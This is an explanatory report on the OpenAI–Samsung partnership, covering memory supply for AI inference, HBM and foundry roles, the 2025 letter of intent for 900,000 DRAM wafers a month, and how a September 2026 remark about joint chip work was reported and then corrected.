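# The OpenAI and Samsung partnership on chips and enterprise AI

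## What OpenAI and Samsung buy from each other

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, wants memory chips from the South Korean group Samsung, and Samsung Electronics, the group's largest company, buys ChatGPT for its staff. On 9 September 2026, Harrison Kim, the head of OpenAI's Korean office, told a press conference in Seoul that OpenAI and Samsung had also made progress on "joint production and research" of OpenAI's next chips, according to KSL's *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation*. Within two days, his office said it had nothing new to announce. On 31 October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met about 50 Samsung executives in Yongin, south of Seoul, but neither company announced a memory deal afterwards, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung to try and secure more*.

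Samsung is buying ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex from OpenAI. ChatGPT Enterprise is the version of ChatGPT for organisations, with data protection and administrative controls. Codex is OpenAI's agent for writing software, though office staff also use it for other work. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Under the agreement described in OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026), both products go to every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea and to everyone in its consumer-device division worldwide.

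### Why running a model takes so much memory

An AI data centre holds thousands of servers, with processors that do arithmetic and memory that holds the numbers they work on. Accelerators, chips that perform many multiplications at once, do most of the heavy computation. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests, such as a question typed into ChatGPT.

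A language model answers a prompt in two phases. In prefill, the processor takes in the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it cannot work ahead because each token depends on the ones before it. Ma and Patterson (2026), both at Google, explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that arithmetic often limits prefill while memory limits decode. During prefill, the processor uses each weight it fetches from memory for every token of the prompt. During decode, it uses the weight for only one token and has to fetch it again for the next, which leaves the arithmetic units idle, as Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

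Engineers write the limit in one line:

speed = min(P, B × I)

P is the processor's peak arithmetic speed, B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the number of operations the processor performs per byte. For a single user in decode, I is only about 1, because each two-byte weight takes one multiplication and one addition. On a current accelerator, arithmetic becomes the limit only when I reaches the hundreds. Below that, speed rises with bandwidth, and a faster processor makes no difference.

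For example, the weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which anyone can download, take up 140 gigabytes, according to Patel and Singh. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, one stack of HBM4, the newest AI memory, delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second, while an ordinary DDR5 server memory module delivers 51. Eight HBM4 stacks, the number on Nvidia's Rubin processor, could therefore pass all the weights to the processor in about 11 milliseconds, which limits one user to about 90 tokens a second. Eight DDR5 modules would take about a third of a second, which limits the user to about three tokens a second.

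Operators reduce the problem by answering many users in one batch, so that a single pass through the weights yields a token for each of them. But every conversation also needs its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far, and the processor must reread that cache for each new token. DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese model, has 670 gigabytes of weights, and each user with a conversation of about 32,000 tokens adds roughly one gigabyte of cache, according to *BOOST* (2026). The caches for 700 such users at once would take up more memory than the model itself, so operators have to buy memory for its capacity as well as its speed.

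Bandwidth is not always the limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested small models serving one user at a time on four Nvidia GPUs. The slowest, the L4, reached about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached only 27%, so something other than bandwidth was holding the H100 back. That setting is closer to a robot's on-board computer than to ChatGPT, where large models serve many people at once. In data centres, the long-term trend is towards bandwidth being the limit. Ma and Patterson calculate that Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, with this bottleneck in mind, and says the chip's architecture reduces data movement (OpenAI, 2026).

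### Memory, foundries and packaging

The partnership's best-known figure is a target of 900,000 DRAM wafer starts a month, which OpenAI (2025) gave for Samsung and its Korean rival SK hynix together. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the working memory of nearly every computer and phone. A wafer is a thin disc of silicon on which a factory builds many identical chips before cutting them apart. Manufacturers state a factory's capacity in wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production each month.

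High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips connected by vertical contacts through the silicon. The stack sits beside the processor in the same package, and this short distance allows far more connections. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data pins, compared with 64 data lines on an ordinary module. At the same signalling speed, this gives it 32 times the bandwidth, which is the gap in the Llama example above.

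This design is difficult to make. Stacks held at most four chips in 2013 and can hold 16 in HBM4. Ma and Patterson found that the price of a gigabyte of HBM rose about 35% between 2023 and 2025, which they attributed to taller stacks and denser chips. Over roughly the same years, the price of a gigabyte of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by about half. In 2026, unexpected demand drove up the prices of every kind of memory.

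Advanced packaging joins chips closely together. An AI accelerator needs it twice, first when the memory maker stacks the DRAM and again when someone mounts the finished stacks next to the processor. The Russian article *Samsung вложит $34 млрд в производство памяти HBM* (2026) explains that one defective contact can ruin a whole module, so a factory with plenty of good DRAM can still produce too little HBM. Samsung began building another HBM packaging plant at Onyang, south of Seoul, on 12 November 2026. It plans to spend about 46 trillion won ($34 billion) there and to start the line in June 2028.

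A foundry is a business that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The largest is TSMC of Taiwan, which OpenAI chose to make Jalapeño, but Samsung runs one too. Foundries sell their work by process node, a generation of manufacturing named in nanometres. A 2nm node is newer than a 4nm node and packs circuits more densely. Memory and foundry work used to be fairly separate businesses, but HBM4 involves both. Its bottom layer, the base die, is a logic chip, and Samsung's own foundry makes it on a 4nm process, with yields that the company calls among the best in the foundry's history, according to the Korean reporter 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*.

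### Which Samsung company does what

"Samsung" is a group of companies, each with its own chief executive, and four of them have dealings with OpenAI.

Samsung Electronics is the most important Samsung company in the partnership. Its Device Solutions (DS) division contains the memory business, the foundry and a unit that designs processors for phones and other devices. Its Device eXperience (DX) division makes phones, televisions and home appliances. The company added a robotics unit to its structure in July 2026. Nearly all its profit now comes from chips. 권 reports that in the third quarter of 2026, DS earned 106.5 trillion won of the company's 107.4 trillion won operating profit, and that memory accounted for about 96% of the division's sales. Samsung does not publish separate results for the foundry, but analysts estimate that the foundry still loses money.

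Samsung SDS, an IT services company, is due to help design, build and run data centres for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. It also resells OpenAI's products to other Korean companies. In October 2025, Samsung (2025) described the reseller partnership as already signed, but Samsung SDS did not announce the signing until 23 December.

Samsung C&T, a construction company, and Samsung Heavy Industries, a shipbuilder, agreed to develop floating data centres with OpenAI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

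Samsung can be OpenAI's memory supplier, chip manufacturer, data-centre partner and software customer, with each company paying the other. These roles are at very different stages. Samsung staff already have ChatGPT, but chip manufacturing is much less advanced. OpenAI Korea says it has announced no plans to develop chips through Samsung, according to The Korea Times' *'Nothing new to announce' on possible chip collaboration with Samsung* (2026).

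### From letter of intent to delivery

A chip partnership usually goes through four steps between its announcement and a steady supply of chips. These steps can overlap. For example, a customer may sign a contract while still testing the chip.

In October 2025, OpenAI and the four Samsung companies announced a letter of intent, a signed statement of plans that normally obliges nobody to buy or deliver anything. Samsung was similarly noncommittal, saying it would "contribute toward" meeting OpenAI's projected demand. Jie (2026) writes in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* that the 900,000 wafers were a production target, not a binding order.

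A long-term supply agreement is a contract over several years that commits both parties to fixed volumes and often sets price terms. Samsung said in October 2026 that it had signed such agreements for memory with ten large customers and was negotiating with ten more. Some of these contracts require the customer to pay 20 to 25% in advance and to take the agreed quantity, according to 조's *AI 거품론에도 HBM 공급 빠듯…삼성, 온양에 46조 투자 속도전*. However, Samsung and SK hynix both state in their quarterly reports that volumes and delivery periods can change with customer demand and business conditions, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits as shares*.

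In qualification, the customer tests samples of a part to check that they work reliably in its product before accepting large quantities. This process can delay a supplier by a year. In late 2024, Evertiq described reported setbacks in Nvidia's quality tests for Samsung's HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. Samsung did not confirm that it was supplying Nvidia until it announced results in October 2025, which Financial News covered in *"Thank You, Memory" Samsung Electronics Achieves Highest-Ever Quarterly Revenue* (2025).

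Volume delivery follows, when the factory ships in production quantities and the customer pays for them. For example, Samsung was sending out HBM4 samples in October 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 HBM4 brought in 60% of its HBM revenue. OpenAI may be among the buyers. According to the market research firm TrendForce, the Korean newspaper Hankyung reported in March 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Samsung would be the only supplier of HBM4 for OpenAI's first chip from the second half of the year. Samsung says it cannot confirm information about customers.

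### Timeline, October 2025 to November 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | OpenAI and four Samsung companies announce a letter of intent on memory chips and data centres | Samsung |
| 23 December 2025 | Samsung SDS announces an agreement to resell ChatGPT Enterprise in Korea | Samsung SDS |
| March 2026 | Hankyung reports, from unnamed sources, that Samsung will supply HBM4 for OpenAI's first chip | TrendForce |
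| 21 June 2026 | OpenAI announces the rollout of ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex at Samsung Electronics | OpenAI |
| 24 June 2026 | OpenAI and the American chip company Broadcom unveil Jalapeño | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Samsung Electronics' executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, visits OpenAI in San Francisco | Korea JoongAng Daily |
| 9 September 2026 | Harrison Kim speaks in Seoul of joint work on OpenAI's next chips | KSL |
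| 10–11 September 2026 | OpenAI Korea states that it has nothing new to announce | KSL; The Korea Times |
| 29 October 2026 | Samsung reports that its HBM for 2027 is sold out | 권 |
| 31 October 2026 | Sam Altman meets about 50 Samsung executives in Yongin | TechRadar |
| 12 November 2026 | Samsung breaks ground on its HBM packaging plant at Onyang | *Samsung вложит $34 млрд в производство памяти HBM* |

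## The September 2026 statement on joint chip work and its correction

OpenAI Korea held a press conference on 9 September 2026 to mark the first anniversary of its Seoul office. Harrison Kim (Kim Kyung-hoon), the office's general manager, spent most of it on ChatGPT's growth among Korean companies, the new model GPT-6 Astra, advertising and a cybersecurity programme. He presented Samsung Electronics mainly as a customer, but the headlines abroad came from one sentence about chips.

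In the English version from Reuters, which the American site KSL republished, Kim spoke of "our joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing". He called it one of the areas where OpenAI had made the most progress with Samsung, but did not elaborate. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, listed among the open questions whether the work concerned successors to Jalapeño, which components Samsung would produce and when mass production might begin.

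Samsung told Reuters that it could not confirm information related to customers. A supplier bound by confidentiality would give the same answer whether or not it had an order, so the reply is not evidence either way. The word "customers" is not evidence either, because Samsung had announced a year earlier that it intended to supply OpenAI with memory.

Kim runs a country office for OpenAI, not its chip programme. The Korean reporter 서 identifies Richard Ho, a vice president who earlier helped develop Google's AI accelerators, as the company's head of hardware.

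### OpenAI Korea's correction

OpenAI Korea soon explained in a short statement that Kim's reference to expanding collaboration concerned the existing relationship, meaning Samsung's adoption of ChatGPT and the October 2025 letter of intent. The company said it had "nothing new to announce". The Korea Times quotes a further sentence: "We have not announced any plans on developing chips through Samsung."

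Reuters dates the statement to Thursday 10 September, while The Korea Times dates it to Friday 11 September. The quotations also differ slightly, and the sentence about developing chips is missing from the Reuters story, so the office may have answered the two outlets on successive days.

OpenAI Korea did not deny that Kim said the sentence, and neither account has it complaining of a mistranslation. It commented on "expanding collaboration", which is closer to the opening paragraph of the Reuters story than to Kim's quoted words. Its sentence about developing chips covers only what OpenAI has announced, so it does not rule out unannounced work between the two companies.

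Still, the correction was a retreat. Kim had listed joint production among the areas with the most progress. Within two days, his office could point only to a software deployment and a nearly year-old letter of intent.

### Kim's remark in Korean

Several Korean outlets covered the same press conference. Kim's remarks are more modest in their reports from that day than in the English quotation, and none of the outlets reported Kim claiming the most progress on joint production.

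Money Today's *OpenAI marks one year since establishment of Korean subsidiary* (2026) quotes Kim as saying that OpenAI and Samsung were collaborating in several areas, "including joint research on next-generation chip production" and Stargate. In this version, the companies research chip production together, which is much less than producing chips together. But the English text is an automatic translation, so its exact word order is weak evidence of what Kim said.

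Two reports in Korean are also narrower. In *오픈AI코리아 총괄 "韓 기업용 챗GPT 이용자 1년 새 28배 늘어"*, 안 (2026) quotes Kim as saying that cooperation with Samsung did not end with the use of ChatGPT. The reporter then says, without quoting Kim directly, that Kim gave next-generation chips and Stargate as examples. In *오픈AI 코리아 1주년, 사용자 수 28배 증가 "한국은 AI 좋은 환경"*, 이 writes of "차세대 칩 생산을 위한 협력" (cooperation for the production of next-generation chips). Oddly, the full sentence describes Samsung as using AI in this cooperation, as if it were still about Samsung's use of OpenAI's software.

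Money Today and 안 put the remark right after Kim's praise of Samsung as a ChatGPT customer. This supports OpenAI Korea's account of the context.

A journalist later asked Kim how the spread of AI would affect the Korean chip industry. According to 안 (2026), in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려"*, Kim answered that OpenAI was working to secure what it needed for future infrastructure, and that cooperation with companies in Korea's semiconductor supply chain was a priority for his office. The Korea Herald's *Overall user base grows 35% as businesses integrate AI deeper into operations* reports much the same answer. Neither article mentions joint production.

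Reuters reported Kim as saying that demand for memory chips would continue to grow. In 안's record of this exchange, Kim speaks of demand for "AI 반도체" (AI semiconductors), a wider term that also covers processors. Unless Kim made the point twice, Reuters changed the meaning slightly. Reuters was paraphrasing, and a news agency should be stricter with direct quotations, but the difference is a reason not to rely too heavily on a single English phrase.

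The word "we" in "the next-generation chips we are developing" is another difficulty, because Korean speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence and a translator into English has to supply one. "We" could mean OpenAI alone or OpenAI and Samsung together. 서, writing the next day, took it to mean both companies and described the chips as being in development with Samsung.

Translation may therefore have broadened Kim's remark. The Korean reports agree with Reuters that he mentioned next-generation chips but differ on how far the work had progressed. They do not prove that translation caused the difference, because they are shortened accounts and none quotes his full sentence in Korean. "Joint production" could be a loose translation of cooperation aimed at production, or the Korean reporters could have condensed a stronger claim.

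The Korean business daily Edaily has the fullest account of the chip talks. Shin (2026), in *Enterprise ChatGPT Use Surges 28-Fold in a Year*, reports that OpenAI was discussing its own AI processing chips with Samsung. Kim said that developing such chips needed a longer-term approach and that the companies were "engaging in in-depth discussions in that area". If Shin's report is accurate, they were talking about processors as well as memory. But "in-depth discussions" describes a much earlier stage than "joint production", and the Reuters story does not include Kim's remark.

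### How headlines went beyond the remark

By 17:22 Seoul time on the day of the press conference, the Samsung news site SamMobile had reported the chip talks as a manufacturing order. Its article *Samsung will make custom AI chips for OpenAI* (Shaik, 2026) stated that Samsung "will manufacture a custom AI chip for OpenAI, likely for AI inference". Neither Kim nor Samsung had said this. The only OpenAI inference chip that had been announced was Jalapeño, which TSMC makes. The article is marked as last updated on 9 September, before OpenAI Korea issued its statement.

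Other headlines announced joint development. *OpenAI牵手三星“造芯”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, says that the companies were jointly developing next-generation chips. Finance.ua's *OpenAI и Samsung будут совместно разрабатывать новое поколение ИИ-чипов* says they "will jointly develop" them, though the article acknowledges that Kim gave no details of the chips, the division of work or the dates. Techzine's *OpenAI and Samsung partner on new AI chips* also treats joint research and production as settled, and does not mention the correction. Even in the English version, Kim spoke of joint work on chips "we are developing". That is compatible with OpenAI and Broadcom doing all of the design, as they did for Jalapeño, and Samsung contributing a part.

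The Russian article *OpenAI и Samsung вместе создают процессоры нового поколения* (2026) describes the companies as creating "processors" together. Kim had said "chips", which includes memory, and memory is most of Samsung's semiconductor business. The change in wording could matter a lot because readers of the headline would not guess that he might have meant memory.

Kim had named chips as an area of progress with Samsung. *OpenAI works with Samsung on next generation chips* (2026), published by the Malaysian outlet Business Today, misstates this in a paraphrase that counts Samsung itself among the most advanced parts of OpenAI's chip work. This makes Samsung sound like a leading partner in the whole programme. The correct quotation appears directly below.

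Claims in some Korean coverage also became bolder. On 10 September, 서 wrote that OpenAI had reported considerable progress in joint research and production, and linked this to Richard Ho's planned visit to Seoul on 30 September to give the opening keynote at the Samsung AI Forum. 서 suggested that a more concrete message about the chips might follow, but the invitation to give this keynote is weak evidence of a manufacturing deal. According to the programme in the same article, Ho would discuss what ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's most advanced models could do for research, engineering and manufacturing, and OpenAI's experience of developing its own chip.

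The correction was easy to miss because Reuters added it as the third paragraph of its story and left the headline and opening unchanged. The updated version still begins by reporting that OpenAI is deepening its cooperation with Samsung. In the added paragraph, OpenAI Korea says that it has nothing new to announce.

### What Kim could have meant

The statement best fits the correction if it referred to memory for OpenAI's own processors. OpenAI Korea pointed back to the 2025 letter, which covers the supply of semiconductors for Stargate. Hankyung had also reported in March 2026 that Samsung would supply the HBM4 for OpenAI's first chip. This work involves some joint engineering, because the memory stacks and the processor have to function in one package. The phrase "joint production and research" could therefore describe it accurately, though it makes the work sound grander than it is.

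The boldest interpretation is that Samsung's foundry will manufacture a processor for OpenAI. *OpenAI, yapay zeka çipi üretimi için Samsung’a göz kırpıyor*, published by the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, makes this case more carefully than SamMobile does. It says that OpenAI had not specified which processor Samsung would work on. It argues that Samsung is unlikely to become a second manufacturer of Jalapeño, because that chip was already in mass production, and that the words "next-generation" suggest its successor. OpenAI could then have the successor made at both TSMC and Samsung, if engineers adapted the design to Samsung's process.

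DonanımHaber offers this as a possibility, which the correction does not rule out. OpenAI Korea said that Kim had not announced such a plan, so SamMobile's "will make" has no support. The statement is consistent with private talks about manufacturing, or with a plan that OpenAI has chosen not to publish.

Packaging is possible but has the least evidence behind it. Samsung could mount memory stacks next to a processor made by TSMC, and "production" might loosely describe that. The Korea Times describes the letter as touching on "advanced semiconductor solutions", a phrase broad enough to include packaging. But Kim does not mention packaging in any of the reports from the press conference, and OpenAI Korea did not mention it afterwards.

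More of the Korean coverage is consistent with early research on a future processor, including the "joint research" in Money Today and the long-term discussions in Shin's article. OpenAI Korea could also describe such research as nothing new, since Samsung (2025) had announced the letter as a plan to "develop future technologies together in relevant fields". However, Kim's claim of "most progress" would be odd for work at such an early stage. He might well have exaggerated, since he was a country manager praising an important customer on his office's anniversary.

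이's account also raises the possibility that Kim was describing how Samsung uses OpenAI's software in making its own next chips. OpenAI had announced in June that Samsung would use ChatGPT and Codex in research and manufacturing, and the ChatGPT rollout comes first in the correction. But if so, both Reuters and Shin misunderstood whose chips Kim was talking about. More likely, 이 conflated two of Kim's points.

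Memory supply under the 2025 letter and early talks about a processor account for most of what the reporters wrote down and for the correction. They would also explain why Kim could speak of chips on Wednesday and his office could say by Friday that there was no news.

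## The 2025 letter of intent and the figure of 900,000 wafers a month

When OpenAI Korea corrected Kim's remark, it referred to a letter of intent that OpenAI and four Samsung companies signed in Seoul on 1 October 2025. Sam Altman, Lee Jae-yong and the heads of the four companies attended the ceremony at Samsung's offices in Seocho, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Forms Comprehensive Partnership with OpenAI, Supports 'Stargate Project' and More*. Altman signed papers with the rival SK Group on the same day. OpenAI announced the Samsung and SK signings together, which helps explain why later reports mix up the terms.

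| Korean party | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics, Samsung SDS, Samsung C&T, Samsung Heavy Industries | Letter of intent | Memory for Stargate; data centres; AI services for companies |
| SK hynix | Letter of intent | HBM for Stargate |
| SK Telecom | Memorandum of understanding | A data centre in south-western Korea |
| Ministry of Science and ICT | Memorandum of understanding | Possible data-centre sites outside the Seoul area |

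Samsung Electronics is to supply Stargate as a "strategic memory partner". In the same announcement, Samsung said its foundry, logic chips and packaging let it offer "unique solutions for OpenAI", but it named no project for them. The announced terms of the letter did not oblige the two companies to make a processor, even if they were discussing one in 2026.

Samsung was also looking into wider use of ChatGPT by its own staff. OpenAI described the memory plan more boldly than Samsung did, but it was more cautious about the data-centre plans of the other three Samsung companies. Samsung wrote of joint development, while OpenAI wrote that the three companies would "assess opportunities" and treated this as a separate agreement from the memory plan.

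### How the companies worded the figure

OpenAI wrote that Samsung Electronics and SK hynix planned to scale up production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". Samsung described the figure as OpenAI's demand, "projected to reach up to 900,000 DRAM wafers per month", and said it would contribute toward meeting it, without stating how much. If OpenAI ends up needing less memory, a chipmaker that had adopted the figure as a production target would have built factories it did not need, while one that had only noted a projection would not have committed to any output.

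OpenAI's target of 900,000 wafers a month makes sense only as the part of Samsung's and SK hynix's output meant for OpenAI, or as new capacity, because the two companies together almost certainly made more than that already. Samsung's DRAM production was on course for nearly 8 million wafers in 2026, about 5% more than the year before, according to Omdia estimates relayed by GMT8 Press (2026). That implies roughly 635,000 wafers a month in 2025. SK hynix had a larger share of DRAM revenue than Samsung in the second quarter of that year, 38.7% against 32.7%, as TrendForce reported.

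SK Group (2025) used the same number for HBM. It wrote that SK hynix would set up a production system able to meet OpenAI's "HBM demand for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers per month", which it called more than double the whole industry's HBM capacity. Samsung's announcement mentions DRAM but not HBM. Financial News (2025) nevertheless reported that both companies would supply up to 900,000 wafers of HBM a month. A gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so a reader who assumes the wrong type will misjudge the amount of memory by about that factor.

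Readers could also count the figure twice. *Samsung, SK join Altman's Stargate AI chip project* (Jie, 2025) gives 900,000 as OpenAI's requirement in its passage on Samsung, then gives SK hynix a production target "also estimated at 900,000". Together these would make 1.8 million wafers a month, but OpenAI's announcement rules out that total because it gives one figure for both suppliers. Samsung could not have met the full amount alone, since 900,000 wafers a month is about 40% more than it made for all its customers in 2025.

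Neither OpenAI nor Samsung gave a year for the figure in its announcement. Kim Yong-beom, a senior adviser to South Korea's president, told reporters that OpenAI was seeking to order 900,000 wafers in 2029, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025). Maeil Business Newspaper's *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips to OpenAI* reports that Samsung and SK hynix will supply 900,000 wafers a month "by 2029". The Reuters sentence leaves out "a month". Taken literally, it would mean 75,000 wafers a month, a twelfth of the announced figure, but the omission is more likely a mistake. Semafor's *South Korea gets a boost in AI race with Stargate deal* (2025) contains a bigger error, giving the figure as 900,000 chips a month even though a single wafer holds hundreds of chips, and often more than a thousand.

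Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* cites a Bloomberg report that Samsung and SK hynix would deliver uncut wafers instead of finished chips. OpenAI would then have to find another company to cut, test and stack them. None of the three companies announced such an arrangement. The figure of 900,000 wafers a month is not evidence for it, because the industry normally measures capacity in wafers. Counting in wafers also lets a customer postpone the choice between HBM and ordinary DRAM.

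### The share of world capacity

The claim that OpenAI had reserved 40% of the world's DRAM comes from dividing 900,000 wafers a month by the world capacity expected for 2025, about 2.25 million. Tom's Hardware put capacity at 2.07 million wafers a month in 2024 and cited analysts who expected it to grow 8.7% in 2025.

The share is probably a little lower now. If the world's DRAM capacity grew by 5% in 2026, the rate Omdia expected for Samsung's output, it reached about 2.36 million wafers a month, and OpenAI's figure would be 38% of that. OpenAI's figure is 22% of the 4.1 million wafers a month that SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, projects for all memory made on standard 300-millimetre wafers in 2026, but that total includes flash memory, which keeps data without power and cannot replace DRAM.

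TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) cites a faster growth rate of 10 to 15% a year from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. At 15%, the share falls to 35%. But the newspaper measures capacity in bytes, so its rate probably includes gains from storing more data on each wafer. The number of wafers grows more slowly, so 38% is the better estimate.

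Not all of these factories could supply an American buyer with AI memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), CXMT, China's biggest DRAM maker, has three plants that can each make about 100,000 wafers a month, but no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. If the world total includes CXMT, leaving it out raises OpenAI's share to about 44%.

All these percentages, including the headline 40%, compare the demand that Korean officials expected in 2029 with factory capacity in 2025 or 2026, so they are not forecasts of OpenAI's share in 2029. If capacity grows by 5 to 15% a year from 2025, the world will be able to start 2.7 to 3.9 million DRAM wafers a month in 2029. OpenAI's 900,000 would then be 23 to 33% of the total, which is still a very large share for one customer.

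### From wafers to gigabytes

The amount of memory on those wafers follows from one line of arithmetic:

gigabytes a month = wafers × working chips per wafer × gigabits per chip ÷ 8

The calculation below uses 900,000 wafers and a chip of 16 gigabits. Dividing by eight converts gigabits, the unit in which the industry measures chips, into gigabytes. The number of working chips per wafer is harder to establish because memory makers rarely publish it, but it can be estimated from the density of the chips.

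SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* gives densities for two SK hynix products. Its DDR4, an ordinary DRAM, stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, and its HBM3 stores 0.16. HBM is less dense because its vertical contacts take up room on each chip. A 16-gigabit chip therefore covers about 54 square millimetres as DDR4 and 100 as HBM3. The usual estimate for the number of whole chips on a round wafer is

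chips = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter, 300 millimetres, and A is the area of one chip. The second term subtracts the incomplete chips at the edge.

Yield is the weakest input. The table uses 90% for ordinary DRAM, which is a guess at what a mature process achieves. For HBM it uses 60%. Chen, a moderator on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, reported that yield for Samsung's newest DRAM, which goes into its HBM4. A forum post is poor evidence, and yields tend to improve as a process matures. The last row is based on 288 gigabytes per AI processor, the larger of the two capacities that TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) lists for custom AI chips in 2026.

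| Step | Ordinary DRAM | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a 16-gigabit chip | 54 mm² | 100 mm² |
| Whole chips per wafer | 1,217 | 640 |
| Assumed yield | 90% | 60% |
| Working chips per wafer | 1,095 | 384 |
| Gigabytes per wafer | 2,190 | 768 |
| Gigabytes a month from 900,000 wafers | 1.97 billion | 0.69 billion |
| Processors equipped a month, at 288 GB each | 6.8 million | 2.4 million |

The 6.8 million in the last row is only for comparison, because these accelerators carry HBM, and ordinary DRAM goes elsewhere in the server. Using all the wafers for HBM instead of ordinary DRAM cuts the amount of memory by a factor of about 2.9. TrendForce expects HBM to take up 22% of DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 but provide only 9% of the bits, which also implies a ratio of about 2.9. The American memory maker Micron puts the ratio at three, according to *Micron reveals HBM requires three times more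 wafer area than DDR5*. Commercial Times gives the highest figure, four.

The amounts in the table are probably too high. If every DRAM wafer in the world yielded as much as the table assumes, with 22% of them going to HBM, the industry would produce about 53 exabytes in 2026 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The Commercial Times forecast that TrendForce cites is about 40. Factories lose output when they change to a new process, and some make older or less dense products than the table assumes. On the other hand, the table's densities come from chips a few years old, and newer ones hold more.

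Scaled down by a quarter to fit the 40 exabytes, the results are about 1.5 billion gigabytes of ordinary DRAM a month, or 0.52 billion of HBM. That much HBM would equip 1.8 million processors a month, or about 1.4 million of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, which is due in 2027 and will carry more memory, at 384 gigabytes each.

Even 1.8 million processors a month, or nearly 22 million a year, is hard to believe as a purchasing plan. Stargate's whole announced budget was $500 billion over four years. Spending all of it on one year's supply would allow about $23,000 per processor, which would have to cover the processor, its memory, the rest of the server and the building that houses it.

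A mixture of memory types is more plausible. Tom's Hardware also thought the deal probably covered both HBM and ordinary DDR5. If half the wafers went to each, there would be enough HBM for 0.9 to 1.2 million processors a month, and about 820 gigabytes of DDR5 for each processor. That is still a huge number of processors, so "up to" in Samsung's and SK's announcements probably means a ceiling that OpenAI might approach if Stargate grew as fast as it hoped.

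TrendForce's estimates support SK's comparison with the industry's HBM capacity. The firm estimated that HBM took up about 18% of DRAM wafers at the end of 2025, or some 405,000 a month if world capacity was 2.25 million. SK's figure of 900,000 is 2.2 times that. TrendForce expects HBM's share to reach 30% at the end of 2027, which would still be fewer than 900,000 wafers a month if world capacity grew at the rate Omdia expected for Samsung.

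### What the letter binds anyone to

The announcements give no price, delivery schedule or division of the wafers between Samsung and SK hynix, and they mention no advance payment or penalty for either side. SK Group said the companies would settle volumes in later discussions. Both letters thus follow the usual pattern for letters of intent, with "no enforceable purchase obligation", as The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM* puts it. The article's headline is misleading because the sellers remain free to sell the memory to someone else.

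The letter is still useful to both sides. Samsung has to decide on factories years before they produce anything, and a large customer's forecast helps it plan. TrendForce considered SK hynix's expansion plans justified by the projected demand. But the forecast cost OpenAI nothing, while a supplier that builds because of it loses money if the orders never come and no other customer wants the memory. Other customers did want it in 2026, so the risk to Samsung was small.

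Investors reacted immediately, lifting SK hynix's shares 12% to their highest in more than two decades and Samsung's to their highest in years, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung, SK Hynix shares leap after OpenAI taps Korea for chips* (2025). OpenAI could show Stargate's partners and lenders that the two largest memory makers were willing to supply it. The South Korean president's office said the partnership gave Korean chipmakers an early foothold in the world's largest AI infrastructure project. Some writers blame the letters for the memory shortage that followed, though demand from other companies was also rising.

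OpenAI may also have gained some priority as a buyer, though not a legally enforceable one. An industry source told Jie in November 2026 that long-term relationships with Samsung and SK hynix were becoming more important to buyers because memory was in short supply. Such a relationship can persuade a supplier to take a call or reserve some samples, but the supplier can still allocate its wafers to whoever pays more. In early 2026, a wafer of ordinary server memory began to bring in more revenue than a wafer of HBM, and TrendForce expected manufacturers to move production between the two according to price. The letter of intent sets no volumes or prices, so it does not protect OpenAI from such shifts.

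Other large buyers have supply contracts rather than just letters of intent. The North American cloud companies finished negotiating multi-year supply agreements in 2026, and price caps in such agreements covered nearly half of purchases in the fourth quarter, according to TrendForce figures in UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found these agreements becoming more common among large buyers. Each agreement leaves less memory for customers with only a letter of intent. SK hynix said in October 2026 that firm contracts and volumes under negotiation effectively accounted for its production through 2029, the year OpenAI was supposed to need 900,000 wafers a month. It did not say how much of that production, if any, was for OpenAI.

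Clubic's *OpenAI a signé des deals pour 40% de la RAM mondiale* claims that neither Samsung nor SK hynix knew the other was signing a similar agreement. This is hard to reconcile with the events of the day, when Lee Jae-yong and SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, met Altman together at the presidential office and the president's adviser spoke to the press about both companies. Perhaps neither knew the other's terms in advance, but that would be a weaker claim.

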